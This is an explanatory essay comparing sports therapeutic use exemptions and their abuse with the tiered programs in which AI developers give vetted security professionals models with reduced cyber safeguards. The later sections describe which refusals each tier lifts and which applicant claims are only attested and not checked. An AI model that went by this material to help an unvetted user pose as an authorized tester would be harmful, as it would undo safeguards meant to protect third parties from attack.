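In 2015, the Cycling Independent Reform Commission, which the UCI had set up after the Armstrong scandal, reported what riders, doctors and team staff had told it in private. In its clearest account of abuse, a rider who admitted doping said someone had told him to claim he had tendonitis to get an exemption for triamcinolone, a corticosteroid, and that he had no trouble getting it. A team doctor believed that riders regularly abused the system, particularly for corticosteroids. Another doctor said some recent big wins were partly due to several teammates using corticosteroids to lose weight so that they could support their leader.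 The commission heard that management had planned this.

One rider estimated that 90% of exemptions were used for performance. The rider could not have seen other riders' medical files, so the estimate is better evidence of distrust among cyclists than of how many of them cheated.

The commission also heard that riders and staff considered exemptions much easier to abuse than the previous system for corticosteroids, in which a rider simply declared what he had taken when he gave a sample. Under that system, most teams made someone responsible for ensuring that not too many riders declared such drugs at once. The commission did not fully explain why exemptions were easier to abuse. Perhaps several declarations from one team looked suspicious to the officials who collected them, while an exemption gave each rider an official approval that nobody would question.

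Requiring a panel to be unanimous protects against favoritism and one doctor's mistake. It would do less to stop the rider who invented a case of tendonitis. Three doctors who read the same false medical history may all believe it, unless they ask for a scan or an examination by a doctor the athlete did not choose.

### A condition that doping can cause

Low testosterone, or hypogonadism, is a real illness, usually treated by replacing the missing hormone. It is an awkward basis for an exemption because testosterone builds muscle and past use of anabolic steroids is a common cause of the condition.

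At least 15 mixed martial arts fighters received testosterone exemptions in about five years. ESPN uncovered this in February 2014, mostly through public-records requests to the state athletic commissions that license fights. PJ Media's *MMA Grants Testosterone Exemptions to Fighters* (2014) quotes its findings at length. By comparison, the International Olympic Committee granted no testosterone exemptions for the 2012 London Games, which had 5,892 male competitors, and the US Anti-Doping Agency granted one in 2013 among thousands of athletes.

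ESPN said the number of exemptions in mixed martial arts dwarfed that of other sports. This is true of the Olympics but less clearly true of baseball. Eleven of the 15 fighters with exemptions were with the sport's two main promoters, which had just under 1,800 fighters under contract, so the rate was a little over 0.6% in five years. Major League Baseball issued six exemptions in six seasons, with about 1,200 players on its rosters, a rate of 0.5%. Both rates are rough because fighters and players come and go, and ESPN may have missed some exemptions.

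Dana White, president of the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), the largest promoter, called the story an embellishment and said that only five of the company's 500 fighters had exemptions, according to MMA Payout's *14 for 14 No. 8 TRT banned by NAC, UFC and others* (2014). One in a hundred is still a high rate for hypogonadism requiring testosterone. A month earlier, the Association of Ringside Physicians (2014), an international group concerned with fighters' health, had stated that the condition was "extraordinarily rare" in professional athletes.

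Fighters could get an exemption without forging anything. Don Catlin, an anti-doping expert who reviewed such requests for the Olympics, said that a fighter could describe his symptoms, a doctor would confirm that his testosterone was low, and the exemption would follow. The low reading could be accurate. Catlin considered the commissions' rules too weak, and no central body made them all follow the same ones.

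A commission needed to establish why an athlete's testosterone was low. WADA's medical guidance tells committees to approve testosterone only for organic deficiency, which has an identifiable physical or genetic cause. Examples include a pituitary tumor, the loss of both testicles, and Klinefelter syndrome, in which a man has an extra X chromosome. Functional deficiency has no such cause and can result from obesity, hard training, other illness or medication. Committees can't tell the two apart from a low testosterone reading alone, so they also need a medical history, an examination, measurements of the hormones that control testosterone production, and often a brain scan or a genetic test.

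Applying for a therapeutic use exemption (TUE) for testosterone takes a lot of paperwork. USADA's *TUE Application for Testosterone*, a worksheet for physicians, calls for a table of hormone measurements, with laboratory results or clinical notes attached to confirm them. It warns that the agency will return incomplete or disorganized applications.

The case of the Brazilian fighter Vitor Belfort shows how hard the question of cause can be. Although he had tested positive for an anabolic steroid in 2006, he had exemptions for three fights in 2013, all in Brazil, and won each by knockout, as Sherdog's *Top 5 Stories of the Week* noted. He planned to ask Nevada for an exemption for his next fight, a championship bout in Las Vegas. Combat Sports Law's *What Vitor Belfort Needs To Prove For a TRT Exemption in Nevada* (2014) predicted that the state would accept most of his case but that he would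 have trouble with the criterion on earlier use. Belfort said the positive test came from a supplement that he hadn't known contained the steroid. That explanation would not have helped him, because the criterion covers even accidental non-therapeutic use of a banned substance.

Nobody has shown that a steroid Belfort took by 2006 caused low testosterone years later. But he had the burden of proving that it did not, and it is not clear how he could have done so unless doctors had found an organic cause. Nevada never had to decide, because on February 27, 2014, its athletic commission voted unanimously to stop granting testosterone exemptions. The chairman told the Associated Press (2014) that no existing ones would continue either. The UFC, California and Brazil soon followed.

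The Nevada rule is still in force. The Nevada Athletic Commission's *Drugs Medications* states that the commission will not consider applications for testosterone replacement but that fighters can still apply for other drugs. The testosterone ban spares the commission from judging what caused a fighter's deficiency, but it also excludes fighters whose need is beyond doubt, such as one who has lost both testicles to cancer.

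Stricter review of applications might have been enough to prevent abuse. New Jersey's regulator, Nick Lembo, reported refusing more than a dozen requests and granting one initial exemption, which the state later revoked (Botter, 2014, *New Jersey's Nick Lembo Responds to Nevada TRT Ban*). But a fighter refused in New Jersey might still find a more lenient commission in another state or country.

After the ban, a lawyer's website obtained some of the fighters' application files. Combat Sports Law's *The TRT Papers* (2016) pointed out that one fighter, who had told Nevada he needed testosterone for a diagnosed and chronic deficiency, kept fighting after the exemptions ended. This is suspicious but does not prove that he lied, because he might have competed in poorer health or found another treatment. The files do not show which explanation is correct.

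### Real athletes with real doctors

A stricter identity check would not have caught anyone in these cases. Armstrong's prescription misstated the date and the treatment, but a real doctor had written it for him. Wiggins's exemptions depended on whether triamcinolone was a reasonable treatment for his asthma, and the fighters' exemptions depended on why their testosterone was low. Doctors can honestly disagree about such questions, so a dishonest applicant often doesn't need to forge a document and may need only a genuine condition and a sympathetic doctor.

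The organizations that granted the exemptions exposed none of these problems, which came to light through teammates' testimony, a newspaper, a broadcaster and a group of criminal hackers. ESPN could get the fighters' records because state commissions are public bodies. Cyclists' medical files are confidential, for good reason, and without the hackers Wiggins's rivals might never have learned that he had an exemption.

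## How common is abuse, and what can audits detect?

The known cases of abuse came to light largely by luck, so we can't use them to estimate how common abuse is. Nobody has a reliable count of the exemptions that athletes have obtained with false or exaggerated claims. But the share of athletes who abuse exemptions can't be larger than the share who have them. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programs for international federations, puts the share of athletes who require an exemption at around 1 to 3%.

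There are four main ways to look for abuse within that small group. Officials can reread the medical files. Researchers can check whether athletes with exemptions win more often, compare the number of exemptions with the number of athletes who would be expected to have the illness, or ask athletes what they have seen and done. Only rereading a file can lead to a decision about a particular athlete.

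### Rereading the files

WADA can use the files in its ADAMS database to recheck almost any approval. A reviewer may notice that the athlete never had the necessary scan, or that nobody considered a permitted drug. But the reviewer has the same documents as the committee that granted the approval, so would probably also fail to detect an invented illness.

There is no readily available count of the exemptions WADA has overturned, so it is hard to say how often it disagrees with a committee. ITA's public dashboard recorded 3,528 applications over seven years, according to Athletics Illustrated (2026). Committees approved 2,361 and rejected 75, a refusal rate of about 3% among the applications they decided. Another 903 were withdrawn or unnecessary, and most of the rest were still under review.

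A 3% refusal rate could mean that nearly all applicants are honest, or that committees believe nearly everyone. The rate also leaves out athletes who gave up when a committee asked for more evidence. The dashboard counts them together with athletes who turned out not to need an exemption, although those who gave up would interest an auditor much more.

The US figures are more informative because they are broken down by type of drug. In 2025 USADA received 187 applications for stimulants, approved 96 and refused 3. The other 88 presumably include applications that athletes withdrew, never completed or did not need. USADA therefore approved 51% of all applications, but 97% of those it decided.

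By contrast, USADA refused six applications for anabolic agents, the class that includes testosterone, which is more than for any other class. Anabolic agents are not among the five classes it approved most often. The fifth, narcotics, had nine approvals, so USADA approved at most nine applications for anabolic agents and refused at least 40% of those it decided. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the hope that committees are hardest to convince when the drug builds muscle and earlier doping can cause the illness.

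Comparing countries is less useful. China's agency, CHINADA (2026), received 160 applications in 2025 and granted 53, or 33%. Athletics Illustrated (2026), citing the state news agency TASS, reported that Russia's agency had approved 79 of the 101 applications it received in the first months of 2026, or 78%. China's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that it is stricter, because many Chinese athletes may have applied for drugs that are not banned, and some of the Russian applications may still have been pending.

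A refused exemption isn't evidence of cheating. World ParaVolley, the international federation for sitting volleyball and its beach version, reviewed seven applications in 2025 and refused two, both for insufficient medical documentation, according to its *Anti Doping Commission Yearly Report 2025* (2026). Those two athletes may have been ill but failed to document it adequately.

A rise in applications does not show that abuse is rising, either. ITA handled about 650 applications in 2023 and 850 in 2025, an increase of 31%. ITA (2026) attributes the growth to federations handing over their exemption programs. That explanation is plausible, but it would be easier to check if the agency also published the number of athletes those programs cover.

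Drug tests can't show whether an athlete abused an exemption, because they detect a drug but not whether the athlete needed it. Officials therefore check each positive result against the exemptions on file. *Summer Olympic sports and female athletes* compares test results from France with those from Australia and New Zealand. The French tests found 95 banned substances, and valid exemptions covered 23 of them. For corticosteroids, exemptions covered 21 of 42. In Australia and New Zealand, exemptions covered 5 of 30 findings. If one of those exemptions was based on an invented illness, officials would still have closed the case.

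### Do athletes with exemptions win more medals?

If athletes were using exemptions to dope, athletes with exemptions might win more than their share of medals. Vernec and Healy (2020), in *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games*, tested this by matching the exemptions in ADAMS with the results of the five Summer and Winter Games from 2010 to 2018. They left out team events because it is unclear how much one exempted player affects a team's result.

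Athletes with a valid exemption accounted for 181 (0.9%) of the 20,139 entries, counting each athlete once for every event they entered. These athletes won 21 of the 2,062 medals.

Athletes with exemptions won a medal in 21 of 181 entries (11.6%), while other athletes won one in 2,041 of 19,958 entries (10.2%). The ratio of these rates, called the risk ratio, is 1.13, meaning that athletes with exemptions were 13% more likely to win a medal. At the other athletes' rate, they would have won 18 or 19 medals instead of 21.

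Part of even that small difference probably comes from national wealth, because rich countries win more medals and have more doctors to diagnose athletes and fill in forms. Athletes from countries that sent more than 250 competitors over the five Games had exemptions in 1.1% of their entries, compared with 0.3% for countries that sent fewer than 50. When Vernec and Healy adjusted for team size, the risk ratio fell to 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.56. The data are roughly compatible with anything from a 31% lower chance of a medal for athletes with exemptions to a 56% higher one.

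That interval is consistent with a lot of cheating. Suppose half of the athletes with exemptions were cheats whose drugs doubled their chance of a medal, and the other half had the same chance as athletes without exemptions. The risk ratio would be 1.5, still inside the interval. The authors calculated that the study had an 84% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.75, which would require even more cheating.

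This test can miss abuse in other ways. An athlete who uses a drug to rise from twentieth place to eighth still wins no medal. An athlete might use an exemption to get lean in the spring and let it expire before the Games. Honest patients might also do slightly worse than healthy athletes despite treatment, which would offset the gains of athletes who abuse their exemptions.

A strong association would not have proved abuse, either. An earlier study did find that athletes with exemptions for beta-2 agonists, the drugs in many asthma inhalers, were more likely to win medals at the Games from 2002 to 2010. The study's suggested explanation was that athletes who train in certain environments are more likely to develop asthma symptoms. Breathing hard in cold air or above a chlorinated pool can damage the airways, so the athletes who train most may be the most likely both to need an inhaler and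 to win.

Vernec and Healy, who both worked for WADA, conclude that doctors can reassure athletes that there is "no unfair advantage" for those who take a banned drug for a diagnosed condition. This goes further than their evidence, because their study found no clear sign of an advantage but could have missed a fairly large one.

The study's simplest figures are more convincing than its risk ratio. Even if all 21 medals won by athletes with recorded exemptions were fraudulent, the other 99% of individual medals went to athletes with no recorded exemption at the time. None of the exemptions was for testosterone or erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells and that endurance athletes have often abused. The most common were for beta-2 agonists (43%) and corticosteroids (22%). Exemptions also became rarer at the Winter Games, falling from 1.7% of entries in 2010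 to 0.5% in 2018, partly because WADA stopped banning some inhalers. The claim that exempted athletes dominate the Olympics is therefore wrong, although some individuals may have abused their exemptions.

*Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games and Paralympic Games* (Vernec, Healy and colleagues, 2024) extends the count to the Olympics and Paralympics from Rio 2016 to Beijing 2022. The study aimed to measure how many athletes had exemptions and for which drugs, not whether those athletes won more medals, so the earlier study remains the main evidence on that question.

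### Attention-deficit drugs in baseball

Another approach is to check whether many more athletes have exemptions for an illness than would be expected to have it. Major League Baseball (MLB) is a good test because it publishes its exemptions by diagnosis every year. Almost all are for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which doctors often treat with stimulants such as Adderall and Ritalin. A healthy player might want the same drugs to stay alert through a long season. MLB runs its own drug program outside the World Anti-Doping Code, so the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) does not review these decisions.

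MLB's *Independent Program Administrator Issues Annual Report* (2025) lists 57 exemptions, 54 of them for ADHD. The Associated Press's *Exemptions for ADHD drugs in MLB drop to record-low 54* (2025) reports that the ADHD total was down from 61 a year earlier. MLB's report for 2013 listed 119.

To find the excess, the table subtracts the expected number of players with ADHD from each year's count. The reports cover the 40-man rosters of 30 clubs, or about 1,200 places. A commonly cited estimate is that 4.4% of American adults have ADHD, which would make about 53 players. The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from the Associated Press's *MLB boosts total of drug tests 25 percent*, and those for 2022 and 2023 from Newsday's *MLB, union say there was 1 positive test* (2023).

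| Year | ADHD exemptions | Share of 1,200 places | Excess over 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 119 | 9.9% | 66 |
| 2016 | 105 | 8.8% | 52 |
| 2017 | 103 | 8.6% | 50 |
| 2022 | 72 | 6.0% | 19 |
| 2023 | 61 | 5.1% | 8 |
| 2024 | 61 | 5.1% | 8 |
| 2025 | 54 | 4.5% | 1 |

Chance can't explain the early figures. If each player independently had a 4.4% chance of having ADHD, the number of cases would typically vary by about seven either way. An excess of 66 is more than nine times that variation, but chance could explain an excess of 8.

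The excesses in the table, 66 in 2013 and one in 2025, depend heavily on the benchmark, so they can't be read as counts of cheats. In some surveys that ask adults about diagnoses, the rate of ADHD is nearer 6%. At that rate we would expect 72 players to have ADHD, so the 2013 excess would fall to 47 and the 2025 count would be 18 below expectation. But only players who take medication need an exemption, and many adults with ADHD don't take any. If half of adults with ADHD took medication, the benchmark of 53 would drop to about 26, and the 2025 count would again be about twice as high as expected.

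Baseball players also differ from the general public in ways that could raise their rate of ADHD diagnosis. They are all men and mostly young, and doctors diagnose ADHD more often in young men than in the population as a whole. Their team doctors may notice symptoms that would go untreated in someone else. Restless children may also be more likely to take up sport. The true rates are somewhat lower than those in the table, because clubs trade and replace players during the year and more than 1,200 pass through the rosters.

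Even a real excess doesn't show which claims are false. Suppose we knew that 66 of the 119 players in 2013 did not have ADHD. All 119 would still have had a diagnosis, and the total would give no reason to suspect one player more than another. Taking away exemptions at random until the excess disappeared would punish many players who do have ADHD.

Finding no excess of exemptions is also weak evidence that there is no abuse. If 20 healthy players got exemptions by faking ADHD and 20 players with ADHD never applied, the number of exemptions would still match the number of players with ADHD.

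The cause of the fall since 2013 is unclear. Reviewers may have become stricter, players may have given up on weak claims, or some may have switched to treatments that do not need an exemption. The annual reports give only the exemptions granted. If MLB also published the number of applications and refusals, outsiders could at least tell whether fewer players were applying or reviewers were refusing more of them.

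I suspect this kind of comparison is most useful for deciding where to look. A rate of 10% in 2013 was a good reason to reexamine how doctors were diagnosing ADHD in baseball. A committee could also compare smaller groups, such as individual doctors or teams, and read the files more carefully from any that account for an unusual number of applications.

### What athletes think

Confidential surveys can reveal things athletes know that never reach a medical file. *Between medical treatment and performance enhancement* (Overbye and Wagner, 2013) surveyed 645 elite Danish athletes with an average age of 22. Of these, 19% had received an exemption at some point, and 4% thought it would be acceptable to receive one without a medical need.

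The 19% is far higher than the 0.9% at the Olympics, but the two figures measure different things. The Danish athletes reported whether they had ever had an exemption, while Vernec and Healy counted exemptions valid during a particular Games. The survey also dates from around the time WADA stopped requiring exemptions for some common asthma inhalers, so many of the Danish exemptions may have been for those inhalers.

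The 4%, about 26 people, measures approval rather than abuse. Some athletes may approve of getting an exemption without an illness but never do it, and others may do it but be unwilling to say on a form that they approve. Still, the figure suggests that most athletes accept that an exemption requires an illness.

Athletes were less confident that others followed the exemption rules. The belief that athletes misuse exemptions was especially common in endurance sports, both among those who had held an exemption and those who had not. Athletes who had been through the system also had less trust in how officials run it. A rigorous process would normally reassure the people who go through it, so these athletes may have found exemptions too easy to get. But they might equally have found the process slow, arbitrary or intrusive.

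Only 43% of the athletes whom the researchers contacted replied, according to a conference abstract by Overbye (2014), so roughly 850 did not. The survey exaggerates distrust if athletes with a grievance were more likely to reply, and it understates bad behavior if those who had cheated were less likely to.

Surveys are also the only one of the four checks that could find athletes who need an exemption but never apply for one. Some may go without medicine because the paperwork is daunting or because they fear that teammates will think they are cheating. They appear in no register, and the only sign of them in the results is that they performed worse than they might have. An exemption system could therefore look strict in the official statistics partly because these athletes never applied.

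Researchers could ask athletes whether they had ever lied to get an exemption. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* took a similar approach to doping in general, asking 1,398 athletes yes-or-no questions about each type of banned substance or method. But few athletes hold exemptions. In the Danish sample, 19% is about 123 people. If 12 of them admitted lying, the estimate would be 10%, plus or minus about five percentage points, before allowing for those who also lied on the survey.

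### The 2016 leak

In September 2016, hackers calling themselves Fancy Bears published well-known athletes' exemptions, which they had stolen from ADAMS. WADA said the hackers had used phishing emails, which trick people into revealing their passwords, to get in through an account created for the Rio Olympics. In 2018, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking.

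The files showed which drugs the athletes had permission to take and when. Those details were enough to raise questions about Bradley Wiggins, which British MPs later took up.

A list of exemptions can't show whether the athletes needed the drugs, or whether a permitted drug would have worked as well. One of the first athletes whose exemptions were exposed was the American gymnast Simone Biles, who had just won four gold medals in Rio. She responded that she had ADHD and had taken medicine for it since childhood. She had followed the rules, but still had to discuss her medical history in public.

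The leak is even less useful for estimating how common abuse is. The hackers chose which athletes to expose, and they had a motive to embarrass Russia's rivals because many Russian athletes had just missed the Games over a state-run doping scheme. Publishing a famous champion's exemption without mentioning the thousands of competitors who had none makes exemptions look far more common than they are.

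ADAMS is useful to auditors because it holds confidential medical information about the world's best athletes in one place, which also made it an attractive target for attackers. Officials in many organizations need access to it, so an attacker has many passwords to try. Any system that requires proof of need will have some version of this problem. For example, an AI developer that asks penetration testers for their clients' authorizations ends up with a list of companies and the systems they are worried about, which would be useful to an attacker.

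### Secret files and public totals

Publishing every exemption would let rivals and journalists look for patterns that officials had missed. It would also expose athletes with depression, infertility or a heart condition to public discussion of their treatment, and some would probably stop taking their medicine.

Publishing totals is a better compromise. In March 2026, the ITA launched a dashboard that shows exemption applications by year, sport, type of drug and outcome, without names. Toby Cunliffe-Steel, a former New Zealand rower who sits on WADA's Athlete Council, welcomed it, saying that hard-to-get information "can lead to confusion or suspicion."

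Totals can also identify people if the groups are small enough. ITA does not break its figures down by country, because there are so few applications that someone might recognize an athlete. Vernec and Healy left sports with one or two exempted entries out of their breakdown for similar reasons. Baseball is less cautious, and its 2025 report lists a single exemption for "hormone function." A teammate might recognize the player from that entry, though it would mean little to a fan.

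The most suspicious patterns tend to involve small groups. If five riders on one cycling team all got corticosteroid exemptions before the same race, a worldwide total would not reveal the pattern, and a figure for that team would nearly identify the riders. An independent auditor should therefore see the details in confidence and publish the findings. The public figures should also include how many exemptions WADA reviews and how many it overturns, which would identify nobody and show whether anyone is checking the committees' work.

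An auditor could go further and have some athletes re-examined. Suppose it picked 100 current exemptions at random, sent the athletes to doctors they had not chosen, and found that every claim was genuine. If 3% of all exemptions were false, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be less than 5%, so the auditor could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 3%. This would work well for type 1 diabetes, which laboratory tests can confirm years later. It would be less reliable for ADHD, where the doctor relies partly on what the patient says, and nearly useless for a chest infection that had cleared up before the re-examination.

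## Who gets reduced cyber safeguards, and on what evidence?

Security professionals can get reduced cyber safeguards by proving their identity and, for offensive work, showing a record in the field. AI developers mostly take their word for how they will use the access. In sport, by contrast, nobody doubts who the athlete is, and the exemption committee spends its time assessing the athlete's medical need.

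OpenAI and Anthropic run the two most developed programs. Both started in early 2026 and now sort users into tiers, with stricter entry requirements for riskier work.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's program began in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. The pilot based access on identity and trust, and a separate invitation-only program served teams that needed more permissive models (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April OpenAI added more tiers and gave the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse less security work.

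OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It therefore preferred objective criteria such as identity checks, which it hoped to automate. For its most permissive model, it required more than proof of identity and at first limited access to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

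In August OpenAI introduced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows what each one covered at the end of November, according to OpenAI. (Red teaming means imitating a real attacker to test an organization's defenses.)

| Access | Intended work | Models with reduced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reviewing and patching code, planning for likely threats, general defense | None |
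| Daybreak Blue | Assessing vulnerabilities, analyzing malicious software, building tools that detect attacks, responding to incidents | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | All the Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and the specialized GPT-5.6 Cyber |

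A Red organization needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model is designed to find exploitable vulnerabilities and trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

Blue users face the same safeguards as everyone else on the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. On the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, they can get reduced refusals only within an organization that also has Red approval. Blue is therefore more useful to an employee of such an organization than to an independent researcher.

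The tiers differ widely in how often models complete the riskiest requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these advanced requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Of the two specialized models available through Red access, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

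Blue made so little difference because it removes only the filters outside the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses what OpenAI trained it to refuse. Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained differently. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a tool that bypasses the Mac password store and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A penetration tester could use that tool to show a client what an intruder might steal.

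These figures don't measure how useful Blue is for the jobs it is meant for, such as analyzing malicious software. OpenAI took its test requests from the offensive end of security work, and the announcement gives no completion rates for those other jobs. Completion rates also don't measure how well a model does the work. On another of OpenAI's internal tests, which scored models on finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

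Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organizations can now apply for Red. When OpenAI launched the tiers, it said both were available to approved individuals as well as organizations. It notes that some individuals may have access to Red as an exception, but does not explain why individuals can no longer apply. The most likely reason is that the conditions for Red are written for employers, whose administrators control how staff sign in and decide who gets access. An independent researcher has no separate administrator. The rule still excludes some people because of how they are employed, even if they do the same work as someone at a large firm.

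According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, approval has no effect for users until an administrator switches Daybreak on, either for chosen staff in the company's ChatGPT workspace or for a particular project that connects to the models through software. A company that wants both must configure each separately. Staff who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through ChatGPT must also turn on a toggle before making a request. These steps are a nuisance, but they let a large company limit the permission to its security team and keep the ordinary safeguards in place for ordinary coding. To confirm that the setup works, OpenAI suggests asking the model for a working exploit of a known flaw in a popular web-development tool, for local testing only.

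### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to organizations it invited. In April 2026 it decided not to release the model to the public, because it judged the model better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in June.

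Anthropic created the Cyber Verification Program for security professionals outside that group. The first version, described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, was free, had a single level of access and covered only the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. In an email to the small company Fintable, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic unblocked basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work (searching for flaws that a company pays outsiders to report).

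On October 6 Anthropic merged the two programs into one with three tiers. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that every tier includes the company's most capable models. The tiers therefore differ mainly in the tasks Anthropic permits, while OpenAI also gives its tiers different models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security operations, incident response, analyzing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
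| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, building offensive tools, exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, and research into the most severe techniques | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

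In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule cannot catch people who don't state their intent. Claude may still block permitted work for approved users, and Anthropic does not seem to have published refusal rates by tier.

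Organizations that apply for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and describe what they can't do with Red Team Access. The second requirement is the closest either program comes to the anti-doping rule that an athlete must show no permitted treatment would work. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only the Defense tier. Anthropic and the US government review each Specialized application together.

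Existing members of Project Glasswing are moving into the Specialized tier. Anthropic had chosen them largely for the importance of their software, but new applicants face a different test. The choice seems to have been productive. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that the partners found between April and July. This figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. It doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the partners have fixed, or how many they would have found with a weaker model.

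### What applicants prove and what they promise

The evidence required depends on the tier and who is applying. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe the work. Reuters mentioned researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities" among those who can apply, but Anthropic's checklist for this tier does not require such a record. Anthropic does ask applicants who cite a bug bounty profile to make sure reviewers can see it.

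Red Team applicants have to show more. An in-house team must prove that its employer has a serious security program by providing the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current security certificate from an outside auditor, or evidence of a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its lead, give its approximate size, and supply one sign of competence, which can be its members' certifications, public research, or a redacted report of an internal test.

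Established testing firms have a shorter list. They need just one of four things in the firm's own name:

- a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities
- authority to assign CVE numbers
- full membership in FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams
- an accreditation for testing, such as CREST

A firm with none of these must instead have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its testing services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

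Only some of this is proof. The table separates what a reviewer can check from what the applicant merely promises.

| Claim | What the applicant supplies | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| This person is real | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Proved |
| The organization exists | Legal name, address and registration number | Proved |
| This person acts for it | An administrator's account, normally on the organization's email domain | Mostly proved |
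| The testers are trained | Certifications | Proved if the reviewer checks with the issuer |
| The firm has done this work before | A public credit for a vulnerability, or a redacted document | Proved by the credit, less certain from the document |
| The access is for defense | A description of the work | Attested |
| The owner of each system authorizes the test | The applicant's confirmation | Attested |
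| Staff have passed background checks | The applicant's confirmation | Attested |

A redacted report is weaker evidence than it looks because the firm has to hide the client's name and details of its systems, which a reviewer would need to check the report with the client. Anthropic prefers links to registries and directories that it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

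Authorization is the most important fact on the list because it separates a penetration test from a crime, but it is hard to prove in advance. While an athlete's illness already exists when the doctor documents it, a testing firm applies for work it will do over the coming months, much of it for clients who have not hired it yet. Anthropic could ask for the signed contract before each test, but that would create much more paperwork for both sides, and clients might object.

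A promise still offers some protection, because the developer already knows who the applicants are when they make it. Applicants who lie could lose their access and perhaps face legal trouble. That risk should deter an established firm with a reputation to lose, but it will do less to deter someone using a stolen identity or an employee who misuses access that the employer obtained honestly.

OpenAI is less specific about evidence. It may ask organizations about their security capabilities, planned work and accounts, and its August announcement also listed legal attestations among its controls. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." That last factor has no parallel in sport, where a committee does not ask whether treating an athlete would benefit anyone else. This factor may favor a large security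 vendor over a small company that only wants to protect itself.

OpenAI's requirements are clearer for individuals, who must be at least 18, have a paid plan, set up stronger account security and verify their identity. Meeting all these conditions does not guarantee approval.

### A small firm applies

Suppose five penetration testers set up a company two years ago. They have done steady work for local businesses but have no CVE credit or accreditation. Claude keeps refusing to write exploits for them, so they apply to Anthropic.

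The firm needs Red Team Access because the Defense tier does not cover penetration tests. It uses Claude on a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense, so it first has to open an account that is eligible for Red Team Access. One of the founders signs in as administrator with a company email address, provides the firm's registration number, and verifies her identity.

She then gathers the evidence for a small firm. The company is old enough, and its website describes its services. Two of the testers hold OSCP, a well-known certification in offensive security, and she links to the issuer's pages so a reviewer can confirm the certifications. She adds a contract from the spring with the client's name blacked out. She attests that the firm has the required security controls, accepts the terms, and submits the application. She can't edit it afterwards.

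The target is two weeks, though she will probably wait longer. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that in the meantime. Once Anthropic approves the rest, she creates a separate workspace, adds the testers named in the application and switches the program on. Every administrator of the account counts toward the limit of 75 users. A firm of five is unlikely to reach that limit, but a larger company that exceeds it loses access in every workspace until its user count is back within the limit.

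The firm's approval covers only internal work, such as testing its own systems, so it needs a second application to use its new access for paying clients. The founder registers the firm's testing as a "managed service," in which the firm's staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. She explains how the service runs and names a company officer to sign off on it. The target for this decision is about a week. If Anthropic meets both targets, the whole process takes three weeks, about as long as a TUE committee usually has to decide on an athlete's application.

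If the firm were only eight months old, it would fail the small-firm test. It could still apply as an established firm, a route with no minimum age, if one of its testers found a flaw in a widely used program and the public credit named the firm. Meeting either set of requirements does not guarantee approval. A freelancer working alone can't apply for Red Team Access. If she registered a company, she would still need either a second certified tester or one of the credentials that established firms use.

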